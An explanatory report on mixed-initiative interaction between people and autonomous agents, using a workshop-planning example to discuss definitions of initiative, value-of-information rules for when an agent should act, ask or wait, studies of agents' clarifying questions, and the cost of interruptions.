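# Mixed-initiative interaction between people and autonomous agents, and how shared representations of goals might manage it

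## What mixed-initiative interaction is

Mixed-initiative interaction is joint work in which a person and an agent can each take the initiative, and the lead changes as the work goes on. An agent here is a software system or robot that takes a series of actions towards a goal someone has given it. Researchers first applied the term to teaching programs that held a dialogue with students, then to planning software and robots, and now to assistants built on language models. In *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), Hearst wrote that each party, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to contribute at the most appropriate time.

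It is difficult to decide when an agent should ask a person for guidance. Asking helps the agent avoid some mistakes but takes the person's attention, and several agents asking at once can need more attention than one person has. A shared record of the goals and the state of the work might help, because agents would need to ask only about what the record doesn't settle.

### A workshop and three agents

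Suppose an organiser delegates the planning of a two-day workshop for forty people to three software agents. The venue agent books rooms, the travel agent arranges journeys and hotels for the speakers, and the catering agent orders the food. The jobs depend on one another, because the hotel should be near the venue and a caterer will want to know whether the building has a kitchen.

On Monday the organiser leads throughout. She tells the catering agent to get quotes from three caterers for two lunches, each with a vegetarian menu. When the quotes arrive, she asks which caterer can deliver before noon, reads the answer, and tells the agent to order from that one.

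On Tuesday the travel agent writes to the organiser unprompted. A rail strike will stop the trains on the first morning, so the agent proposes bringing eleven speakers in the evening before, which means paying for an extra hotel night for each, and asks whether it may book the rooms. She agrees. The agent raised the subject and worked out the plan, and the organiser only had to respond.

On Wednesday she tells the venue agent to book the university hall she used last year. The agent takes the lead when it replies that the hall has one room free on the second day, while the programme needs two, and suggests a conference centre by the station. She takes the lead back in the third message, turning down the centre because she wants to stay on campus and telling the agent to put the second session in the library.

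### What counts as initiative

A person or agent takes the initiative by taking the next step in joint work without waiting for an instruction. The step may be an action, a question, a proposed goal or a move to take control. Traum (1997), in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, compares this to chess and go, where a player has the initiative when she is free to use her move for her own plans, and loses it when her opponent's move forces a reply. In conversation, a speaker has the initiative when they pursue their own objectives as well as responding to the other speaker. Traum modelled the lack of initiative as an obligation to respond, which one party can impose on the other by asking a question. In this model, an agent that asks a person a question takes the initiative from them, even when the answer is easy.

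Older research on conversational systems was less settled. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, collect three definitions from it: controlling the flow of a conversation, exercising a power to carry out a task, and taking over a conversation by presenting a goal. The workshop example shows how these differ. If the organiser has already planned which rooms she wants and in what order to book them, and the venue agent opens with questions about seating and wheelchair access, the agent controls the conversation even though the plan is hers. If the catering agent orders lunch overnight without saying anything, it has carried out a task without leading a conversation. If the travel agent suggests streaming the talks for people who cannot come, it has presented a goal that nobody gave it but has not yet acted on it.

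In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown named the two leads in the first of those cases. Dialogue initiative is the lead in deciding what the conversation is currently about, and task initiative is the lead in developing the plan. In their example, a student wants to take a certain course to meet a requirement and asks who teaches it. An adviser who only gives the teacher's name takes neither lead. An adviser who objects that the student lacks a prerequisite takes the dialogue initiative, and one who also recommends a different course takes both. The venue agent took both on Wednesday. If it had stopped after reporting that the hall had only one free room, the organiser would have kept the task initiative.

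They also labelled who held the task initiative and who held the dialogue initiative in every turn of the TRAINS91 dialogues, which are recorded conversations about planning rail shipments between a "manager" and a "system". The manager held both in 69.8% of turns. In 26.3%, the manager led the task while the system led the dialogue, so any account that assumes a single leader would be wrong for about a quarter of the turns.

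That share is a poor basis for generalizing, though the distinction itself does not depend on it. Three coders who labelled a sample agreed only moderately, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.57 for task initiative, below the 0.67 that researchers commonly require for even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown attribute the low kappa to the lopsided distribution, which they admit is unrepresentative of collaborative dialogue. Some of the lopsidedness came from the set-up, since, as Traum notes, the TRAINS instructions gave the user the lead in making the plan.

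The opposite split, in which the system leads the task and the manager leads the dialogue, occurred in four of 1,042 turns. Chu-Carroll and Brown expect it to be rare because proposing an action is also an attempt to steer the conversation. That reasoning holds for parties who can only talk, but an agent with access to a booking site can lead the task without saying anything. The overnight lunch order is an example of this split.

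### When initiative is mixed

Traum points out that "mixed" has two readings. A game may count as mixed because the initiative passed between the players, or because the rules allowed either player to gain it, even if it never changed hands. The definition at the head of this section requires both. Jiang and Arkin emphasize the rules and make them strict, counting initiative as mixed only when each team member has the authority to intervene and seize it from whoever holds it.

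Even among people, that authority has limits. Yang, Heeman and Hollingshead (2004), in *Towards understanding mixed-initiative in task-oriented dialogues*, argue that control belongs to whoever opened the current segment of the conversation, and deny that either speaker is free to lead at any time. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, found that control passes between speakers in radically different ways in task dialogues and in advice-giving. An agent for the workshop would need a rule of this kind about when it may interrupt.

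Jiang and Arkin compare systems by asking what initiative the human and robot share, when each takes it, and how they hand it over. To answer the first question, they divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and count the phases in which both human and robot may take the lead. A system with no shared phases is "disjoint", and a system with one, two or three is slightly, mostly or significantly joint, respectively.

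Systems differ in when they take the lead. A reactive system does so when a sensor or event triggers it, a deliberative system first weighs the benefits and drawbacks, and a hybrid does both. Handover may be explicit, as when the robot warns the person before taking over, or implicit, with each side anticipating the other. It may also switch between the two, or happen without any coordination. Implicit handover works only if both sides share an accurate understanding of the task and of each other's responsibilities, which is one reason for interest in shared representations.

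In these terms, the travel agent's strike message was explicit, and it showed that the agent and the organiser share at least the planning phase. The message was reactive if it came from a rule that fires on any news of a strike, and deliberative if it came from weighing the extra hotel nights against the risk of missing speakers.

Jiang and Arkin sorted sixteen robot systems this way. Although the systems' designers had called them all mixed-initiative, eight were disjoint. Seven shared a single phase, typically control of the robot's motion, and one shared all three. The disjoint systems included MAPGEN, a planner that NASA used in running its Mars rovers. Jiang and Arkin call MAPGEN successful, though the user initiated every planning operation in it.

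The strict test suits disaster robots better than planning workshops. The one system that shared every phase could infer extreme stress or panic in its operator from physiological sensors and then abort the mission, which a designer could reasonably want. Few organisers would want a catering agent to take the choice of menu away from them. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people and agents negotiate control as the work proceeds, but also that the person be able to override the agent at any point. This report uses a similarly loose definition. The agent must be able to act, ask or propose unprompted, and the person must be able to take back the lead, but the agent need not be able to overrule the person.

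### Origins, and what the term leaves out

The first known use of the term was in 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a computer-assisted instruction system designed to hold a dialogue with students. Matthews and McKeown (1984), in *Taking the Initiative in Problem-Solving Discourse*, studied transcripts of student advising and observed that people often take charge of a conversation to supply information the other person needs but has not requested. Language programs at the time could not do this.

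In the 1990s the question moved to desktop software. In a well-publicised dispute, one side wanted intelligent agents that would meet the user's needs automatically, while the other wanted direct manipulation, meaning graphical interfaces in which the user acts on visible objects and controls each decision. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two, using a scheduling program called LookOut as its example. Its rule for when an agent should act, ask or wait has shaped later work.

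Both extremes in that dispute fall outside mixed initiative. Under full automation, the organiser would state her goal on Monday and receive a finished workshop on Friday, without being involved in between. Under direct manipulation, she would fill in the booking forms herself, and the software would do nothing between clicks.

Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997), working at NASA's Johnson Space Center, introduced human-robot teams to work on mixed-initiative interaction in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*. They described a scale of control that starts with teleoperation, in which a human commands every movement. The robot does progressively more alone under guided control, traded control and supervisory control. At the far end of the scale, humans and robots work as a team, each with full autonomy.

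A system that stays at one point on such a scale has a fixed level of autonomy, and its initiative is not mixed. Jiang and Arkin give the example of a search-and-rescue system in which the robot looks for victims while the operator drives, and neither can take over the other's job. A venue agent that may draw up a shortlist but may never book a venue or question the brief would also have a fixed level of autonomy.

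Traded control is closer to mixed-initiative interaction. The robot works alone for most of a task, a human takes complete control for a difficult stretch, and the robot then resumes. Kortenkamp and colleagues treated this as a kind of mixed-initiative interaction, but it is narrower than the general idea because the human and robot trade the execution of a task, and neither has to propose a goal or raise a doubt. In Kortenkamp and colleagues' early versions, only the human could start a change in the level of autonomy.

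Their paper is most useful on what goes wrong when control returns to the robot. In an example from their simulated space station, the user means to pick up a light with the robot's left arm but commands the right arm by mistake, and it grasps a fire extinguisher. The robot is monitoring for a left-arm grasp, so it waits until the user picks up the light with the left arm, then carries on with the extinguisher still in its right hand. It can detect the extinguisher only because the programmers had added a check of the other arm for when a human does the grasping. Similarly, if the workshop organiser rings the hotel and moves two speakers to another night, the travel agent will go on planning from the old list until something corrects it.

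Language-model agents raise all of these concerns at once, because they hold a dialogue, use software tools, pursue goals over many steps and can delegate to other agents. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on human-agent interaction published since 2019 because, in their view, earlier guidelines had mainly addressed bounded tasks such as search and recommendation. How much initiative the new agents take is debatable. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical work without experiments, Ferreira (2026) argues that most of them still start only in response to something external, such as a request, a schedule or an event, and that they lack a way to judge whether a situation calls for any behaviour. By the definition used here, an agent responding to an outside trigger can still take initiative. News of the strike may have prompted the travel agent to act, but nobody had told it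 to propose earlier arrivals.

### Three hard cases

An agent that only asks permission does not necessarily take the initiative. Kortenkamp and colleagues built a similar semi-autonomous mode, in which the robot stopped before each basic action and asked whether the human or the robot should carry it out. Their requirements included a way to approve groups of tasks together to avoid repetitive queries. If the catering agent asks before every email because the organiser's settings require it, it is following a standing instruction and shows no initiative. It takes the initiative in choosing what to raise if it handles the routine emails alone and brings her only the contract with a cancellation fee. In both cases, it may lack the authority to sign.

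An agent that acts silently but can be stopped is harder to classify. Suppose the travel agent books refundable flights overnight and the organiser can cancel any of them the next day. Jiang and Arkin would call this one-sided, because she can intervene in the agent's work but it cannot intervene in hers. The looser definition includes it only if she finds out in time to cancel. If her right to cancel expires before she learns of a booking, the arrangement is full automation in practice.

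In the last example, the venue agent writes to remind the organiser that the hold on the university hall lapses at five on Friday. The agent has taken the dialogue initiative by choosing the moment and the topic, much as the advisers in Matthews and McKeown's transcripts did. It has not taken the task initiative, because it proposed nothing. The organiser doesn't have to reply, but she still has to read the message.

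### Questions, approvals, notices and interventions

A request is any message from an agent that needs an answer. It is either a clarifying question, in which the agent asks what the person wants or knows, or an approval request, in which the agent asks permission for a specific action or plan. A message that needs no answer, such as the Friday reminder, is a notice. In an intervention, the person steps in to correct, stop, redirect or take over the agent's work, whether or not the agent asked.

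| Kind | In the workshop | What it achieves | What it costs the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Do any of the speakers need step-free access?" | Information the agent can use in this choice and in later ones | Recalling the answer, finding it out, or making up her mind |
| Approval request | "May I sign this catering contract?" | A check before the action takes effect | Examining the contract, if the check is to be worth anything |
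| Notice | "The hold on the hall lapses at five on Friday." | A chance to step in | A glance, or a missed deadline if she overlooks it |
| Intervention | She cancels the conference centre and asks for the library | A correction the agent may not have known it needed | Watching the work, and understanding it well enough to change it |

The two kinds of request also tend to differ in who leads the conversation afterwards. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's catalogue of conversational cues, a question that seeks a plain fact usually gets a direct answer, and the asker keeps the lead. A question about whether a plan is any good calls for analysis, and the dialogue initiative often passes to the person who has to judge the plan. Most clarifying questions resemble the first kind, and approval requests resemble the second. For example, an organiser asked to approve a catering contract may well propose a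 different menu.

Notices interrupt people even when they require no response. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their review that people have little tolerance for non-urgent interruptions, and they advise agents to respond by default and start exchanges sparingly. If the person is watching, their interventions can save the agent from having to ask. But the agent then has to find out what the person changed before it can safely go on, as the fire extinguisher example showed.

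A single message often mixes these kinds. In its message about the strike, the travel agent reported a problem and asked the organiser to approve a plan. She approved the eleven hotel rooms but did not say whether she would always pay extra to have speakers arrive on time. If a similar choice comes up over the return journey, the agent will have to guess or ask again.

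## When an agent should act, ask or wait

Suppose a second strike threatens the trains home from the workshop. The travel agent can book the eleven speakers another night, ask the organiser whether she wants that, or do nothing unless she brings it up. She paid for extra nights once and may well do so again, but the hotel gives no refunds. Horvitz proposed that an agent in this position compare the expected value of each option, using the probability that the person has the relevant goal and a few judgements about how good or bad each outcome would be.

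### LookOut

LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling program, ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from the user's actions. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still click its icon. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. In one mode, it asked through an animated character that spoke and listened for a reply. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

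Several features made LookOut's mistakes less disruptive. If it could not find a day and time in a message, it displayed the most likely week instead of guessing. If the user ignored a question, it withdrew the question after a while, and did so sooner when the user was less likely to want help.

LookOut also delayed its offers to avoid interrupting people who were still reading. Horvitz's team timed how long people spent on a message before turning to their calendars, and found that this time increased with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used that curve to decide when to make an offer. "Waiting" can therefore mean leaving a matter alone or putting off an offer until a better moment. The paper does not report a trial testing whether users were better off with LookOut.

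### The two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the organiser wants the extra night. Let booking be worth 1 if she wants it and −2 if she does not, and let waiting be worth 0. The expected value of booking is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2,

which is above zero only when p exceeds 2/3. An agent that could not ask should book if p is above that figure and otherwise leave the matter alone.

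Now suppose the agent can ask the organiser and get a true answer, but asking reduces its gain by c. Before subtracting c, it gains 1 by booking if she says yes, and 0 by doing nothing if she says no. The expected gain from asking is therefore p − c. Asking is better than waiting when p > c, and better than booking when p − c > 3p − 2, which simplifies to p < 1 − c/2. The agent should ask when p lies between c and 1 − c/2.

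| p | Value of waiting | Value of asking, c = 0.2 | Value of booking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −1.70 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Book |

At c = 0.2, the agent asks when p is between 0.2 and 0.9. At c = 0.6, it asks only when p is between 0.6 and 0.7. Once c reaches 2/3, the two thresholds meet and the agent should never ask.

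For other stakes, let B be the gain from a wanted action and L the loss from an unwanted one. The threshold between waiting and asking becomes c/B, which depends on the possible gain, and the threshold between asking and acting becomes 1 − c/L, which depends on the possible loss. If the loss from an unwanted room is 4 instead of 2, the agent should keep asking until p reaches 0.95.

Horvitz pointed out that the person's situation changes these values. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the agent should require a higher probability before acting. It does less harm on a large screen, because a calendar window covers less of it. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold for acting falls.

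LookOut's users could set the values of the outcomes or choose the two thresholds directly. Choosing the thresholds implies a judgement about those values. An organiser who picks 0.2 and 0.9, for example, has in effect judged an unwanted booking to be twice as bad as a wanted one is good.

### The value of information

The same comparison works with any number of actions and any question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents built on language models. The agent first finds the best action on what it knows now. For each possible answer, it then finds the best action it could take after hearing that answer, and averages the results by how likely each answer is. The value of information is the improvement:

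VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

Here q is the question, y ranges over its possible answers, and EU(a) is the expected utility of action a. Each maximum is over the available actions. For each candidate question, the agent subtracts the utility lost by asking it from its VoI. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a net value above zero.

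For the hotel rooms, the value of information equals p when p is below 2/3, because without an answer the agent would do nothing. Above 2/3, it equals 2(1 − p), the expected loss that a "no" would prevent. The value peaks at 2/3, when p is also 2/3, so no question is worth asking if asking it causes a loss greater than 2/3.

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this long-known result, showing that an agent that would act the same way whatever the answer gains nothing on average by asking. If the train has no reserved seats, the travel agent should not ask whether speakers prefer the aisle, however uncertain it is about their preferences.

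Many methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty, without considering how much the answer would improve the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared this approach with their own program, REVOIR, which estimates that improvement. They tested both on ambiguous factual queries with a simulated user. With a small language model, REVOIR reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after 5.6 questions per query. The version that minimised uncertainty asked up to nine questions, and its score stayed just under 0.54. REVOIR was only slightly more accurate, and the reduction in questions is the more useful result.

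The saving was larger in simulated cooking tasks, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences, roughly as many as a program that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. General reasoning was a poor substitute for the calculation. At its higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve.

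An agent can also learn by acting, because the person may correct the result. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections combined, while the other methods needed more. The agent in the worked case would also ask less if the organiser could cancel unwanted rooms at a loss of 0.3 instead of 2. At c = 0.2, it should then ask only when p is between 0.2 and about 0.33, and above that it should book and let her object. This holds only if she notices in time and the 0.3 includes the effort of checking.

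### When the inputs are wrong

All of this assumes that the agent's estimate of p is about right. Suppose the travel agent puts p at 0.95 in cases where the organiser wants the rooms only 70% of the time. It books the rooms, which has an expected value of 0.1. Asking first would have had an expected value of 0.5, after subtracting 0.2 for asking.

Dong and colleagues checked how often language models' top guesses were correct at each level of stated probability. The models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases. This is awkward because the researchers valued a correct diagnosis ten times as highly as a correct animal guess.

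Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did badly when the penalty for asking was high. In a guessing game that combined animals and diseases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the rule scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0.

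If its probabilities are accurate, an agent that asks only when the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking cannot do worse on average than one that never asks. The agent was therefore probably overestimating what it would learn, though some of the shortfall may be due to chance. A value-of-information gate also gave weak results in the interruption-budget study discussed in a later section.

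The cost of asking, c, is even harder to estimate. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, which they admit is a simplification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user limit how many words they read and write, and penalise only messages that exceed the limit. A word count doesn't reflect the fact that the organiser was in the middle of a lecture. Errors in c matter most near a threshold. For example, at p = 0.8, the travel agent should ask if c is 0.3 and book if c is 0.5. Estimating how interruptible someone is falls under the topic of sharing attention, but letting people set their own thresholds, as LookOut did, avoids some of the problem.

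People also give wrong answers, because they misread the question, misremember or haven't made up their minds. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking about the rooms at c = 0.2 is worth 1.1p − 0.4, and the range of p in which the agent should ask narrows from 0.2–0.9 to about 0.36–0.84. At p = 0.5, the net value of the question falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR was reasonably robust to an inattentive simulated user, but they have not yet tested it with real people.

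### What makes an exchange unnecessary

The value of information can be used to test whether a request was worth making. An exchange is unnecessary if its expected benefit, judged on what was known at the time, was smaller than the burden it imposed. For a question, that means the VoI was smaller than c. The same test applies to the organiser's interventions, using her uncertainty instead of the agent's. If she stops the catering agent to check an order that was almost certainly right and easy to change, the check probably wasn't worth the interruption.

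The agent has to decide whether to ask based on what it knows before it hears the answer. Suppose the catering agent is 99% sure that the organiser wants it to sign a contract. Signing is worth 1 if she does and −50 if she does not, because the cancellation fee would use up the budget. Signing without asking has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Asking first, at c = 0.2, has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. Asking is therefore better, even though the organiser will almost always say yes and the agent will then do what it would have done anyway. If signing against her wishes were worth −2 instead of −50, the question would have a VoI of 0.02, which is less than c, and the agent would not need to ask.

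Counting every answer that changed nothing as an unnecessary exchange would therefore overstate the number of unnecessary exchanges. A better method is to group similar requests and estimate how often the answer is "no" and how much harm each "no" prevents. If one contract in a hundred is wrong and each wrong one costs 50, each confirmation saves 0.5 on average.

Suppose the venue agent asks whether any speakers need step-free access, and the organiser had answered that in a planning document a week earlier. If the agent could have opened the document, "what was known at the time" includes its contents, and the question was unnecessary because the agent could easily have looked up the answer. If the document was in a private folder, the agent had no easier way to find out, so the question may have been justified, although the organiser could have avoided it by sharing the folder.

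### What sharing could change

A shared record of goals would change p. Suppose the travel agent starts at p = 0.6, where it should ask if c is 0.2. If the record states that no speaker should have to travel home overnight, whatever the expense, p might rise to 0.95 and the agent can book. If it states that the first set of extra nights was a one-off, p might fall to 0.05 and the agent can drop the idea. If a vague entry only raises p to 0.7, the agent should still ask. An out-of-date entry is worse than no entry if it makes the agent confident of the wrong thing.

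Sharing attention would improve the agent's estimate of c, the penalty for asking a question. Suppose c is 0.2 between meetings and 0.6 during a lecture, and an agent that can't tell which it is assumes 0.4. At p = 0.5, that agent will ask at either time. An agent that knows she is lecturing will not ask, or will wait until she finishes if the rooms will still be available.

A person who can see the agent's status can better decide when to step in. If the organiser can see that the agent has rooms on hold and will confirm them at five, she can stop a mistaken booking before it is confirmed. She also needs less explanation to answer the agent's questions, which lowers c.

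An agent may need to ask more questions when they become easier to answer. When c falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the width of the range of p in which the agent should ask grows from 0.1 to 0.7. A good status display could therefore lead to more questions, all of them worth asking. Comparing the number of messages before and after the display was added would then make it look like a failure.

### Missing information in long tasks

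So far the agent has faced a single decision, but Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied tasks that take dozens or hundreds of actions. They made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting information from fully specified ones in three existing benchmarks. The benchmarks were MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing code. The missing information could concern the goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a threshold or date range), an input (which file or database to use) or the context (background needed to interpret the task).

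Trial runs showed how much each deletion mattered. Agents always failed in some versions, had mixed results in others, and reliably worked out what was missing in the rest. The researchers then gave five leading models of the time a tool for asking questions. A simulated user answered questions about the deleted information and told the agent to use its judgement on anything else. Each model had three attempts at each version, and the main score was the share of versions it completed at least once.

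When instructions were incomplete, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of MCP-Atlas tasks without asking and 78% when it could ask. With full instructions it completed every task, largely because Pu and colleagues had kept only tasks that it and two other models could complete.

Being able to ask questions raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas by 32 percentage points each. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts and averaged 1.73 questions in those attempts, while Sonnet asked in 73% and averaged 1.11. GPT-5.2's extra questions seem to have helped it little there, though the models also differ in other ways. Its readiness to ask did help on code repair, where its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of its code repair attempts and did not improve on the same measure.

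Pu and colleagues compare models by gain per question, which can favor models that ask too little. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio because it asked in only 18% of attempts, but Opus gained more overall. The value-of-information rule would compare the total gain with the total burden of the questions on the user, but *LHAW* does not quantify the burden of interruptions.

It does test whether agents respond to being told how disruptive a question would be. The researchers told Sonnet either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the busy one.

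The 124 questions to the busy user added about 40 points of progress each on the task concerned, and the 142 additional questions to the waiting user added about 19 each. The additional questions were not worth asking if interrupting someone outweighs about a fifth of a completed task. Sonnet was also fairly good at choosing when to ask, averaging 0.99 questions per attempt when the gap was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was busy.

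The questions were often poor. A language model acting as judge found faulty questions in 97% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question, and in 45% of the Gemini 3 Flash attempts that did. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. The judge also found that GPT-5.2 asked for too much in 38% of its attempts with questions.

### How the value of a question changes during the work

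If an agent waits to ask, the answer may no longer be useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of the *LHAW* versions. They turned off the tool for asking and supplied the missing information themselves, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the model typically needed with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each version with full instructions and without ever supplying the information. The experiment included 6,048 runs on four models, one of which was tested only on MCP-Atlas.

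The table gives the average chance of at least one success in three attempts, for the cases with enough data to be informative.

| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
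| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early helped agents far more than learning it late. Gulati and colleagues explain that a late answer helps less when more of the agent's work depends on the missing fact. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, and the models produced the wrong file format unless told otherwise. When they were told at the 10% point, they used the right format from the start. When they were told halfway through, two of the three had to discard several steps. A missing input does less damage early on than a missing goal, because an agent can often find the right table by looking through the database.

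The MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. In practice, the agent should settle the goal before it starts.

Gulati and colleagues overgeneralize when they claim in their abstract that clarification past the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal, a constraint or an input at the 90% point still did clearly better than those that never learned it. On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal late made almost no difference, and only learning inputs late did noticeable harm. On TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, so timing could make little difference. The samples are also small, with between 18 and 31 pairs of model and task version for each row of the paper's table.

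The researchers also let three of the models choose when to ask, in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, halfway is late to ask about the goal, but on TheAgentCompany the timing of goal information had no reliable effect.

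An agent deciding whether to hold a question until the person is free therefore has to weigh the smaller disruption against the risk that the answer may be less useful by then. For the travel agent, asking about the extra night becomes much less useful once it has paid for the rooms. Until then, it can hold the question and do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as booking taxis for the first morning.

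### Questions judged one at a time

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the value-of-information rule so that the agent evaluates only the next question, which they acknowledge is short-sighted. An agent can miss questions that are worth asking only if they are asked together.

Suppose a coach to the station is worth booking only if the university will pay for it and most speakers are leaving at the same time. The agent gives each condition an independent probability of one half, and booking is again worth 1 if both hold and −2 otherwise. A "yes" to either question would raise the chance that both hold from 0.25 to 0.5, still below the 2/3 needed to book. Neither answer alone could change the decision, so an agent that evaluates the questions separately gives each a value of zero and never asks. Both answers together are worth 0.25. If each message subtracts 0.2 from that value, sending both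 questions in one message is worthwhile, provided that the second question adds little work. Asking them in turn subtracts 0.3 on average, more than the answers are worth, because the agent has to send a second message half the time.

Batching questions conflicts somewhat with Pu and colleagues' finding that compound questions were the most common fault. A numbered list in one message might keep the benefit of batching without the confusion, but their study did not test this.

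A question can also affect how the person responds to later ones. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, propose that the agent plan for this. Their model tracks the state of the task, who has the initiative and how responsive the person is. If the person's engagement is declining, the agent might delay, seek confirmation or carry on alone, depending on how each choice would affect later engagement. The published version is a short outline without experimental results. It also covers only one person and one agent, so it does not address cases where the venue, travel and catering agents each send a question that would have been worth asking by itself.

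## How questions and approval requests overload people

Suppose that on Thursday morning the organiser is writing the workshop programme. At 10:05 the venue agent asks whether the library session needs microphones. At 10:07 the travel agent asks whether a speaker may fly instead of taking the train, and at 10:08 the catering agent asks permission to pay a deposit. Each request would be worth making on its own, but together they cause three problems. The organiser has to find her place in the programme again after each answer. The travel and catering agents wait while she answers the question about microphones. If the agents have already sent her forty harmless requests that week, she may approve the deposit without reading its terms.

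These problems need different remedies. A second organiser, for example, would shorten the queue but would not help someone who has stopped reading what she approves.

### Switching between tasks

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured how interruptions affect office work. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager and answered three sets of twelve emails as quickly, correctly and politely as possible. They completed one set without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" in another room telephoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. The supervisor asked about staffing in one set and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

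The times in the table exclude time spent on the interruptions themselves. People rated their stress, frustration, time pressure and effort on a 20-point scale.

| Average | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
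| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the emails sooner when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and they were no less accurate or polite. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster and write less to make up for the time they expect to lose. With same-topic interruptions, the emails were about 7% shorter and took about 11% less time, so brevity may account for part of the difference. But stress ratings rose by about a third after only about twenty minutes of interrupted work, and the experiment was too short to show whether people would get used to the interruptions or get worse.

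If an agent estimated the cost of asking, c, only from the time its user lost, it would conclude from these results that interruptions help. The estimate has to include strain too, and it may need to vary by person. People who were more open to new experiences finished interrupted work faster, as did people with a stronger need for structure, which surprised the researchers. The two traits together explained only 14% of the variation.

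Recovering context may still take time. Mark and colleagues point out that people could have worked slowly just after each interruption and then hurried to catch up, and that their measurements would not have shown this. The popular claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption does not come from this experiment. The nearest figure in it is 22.8 minutes, which is how long people took to answer twelve emails without interruption.

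Interruptions on the same topic were no less disruptive than those about hot dogs. Office workers in an earlier field study had reported that same-topic interruptions were helpful, so people may misjudge how disruptive they are. The travel agent should therefore not assume that a question about the workshop is harmless because the organiser is already working on it. The emails in the experiment were short and separate from one another, so participants had little context to lose. An organiser halfway through fitting twenty talks into two days would have much more to reconstruct, so the experiment probably understates how much an interruption would disrupt her.

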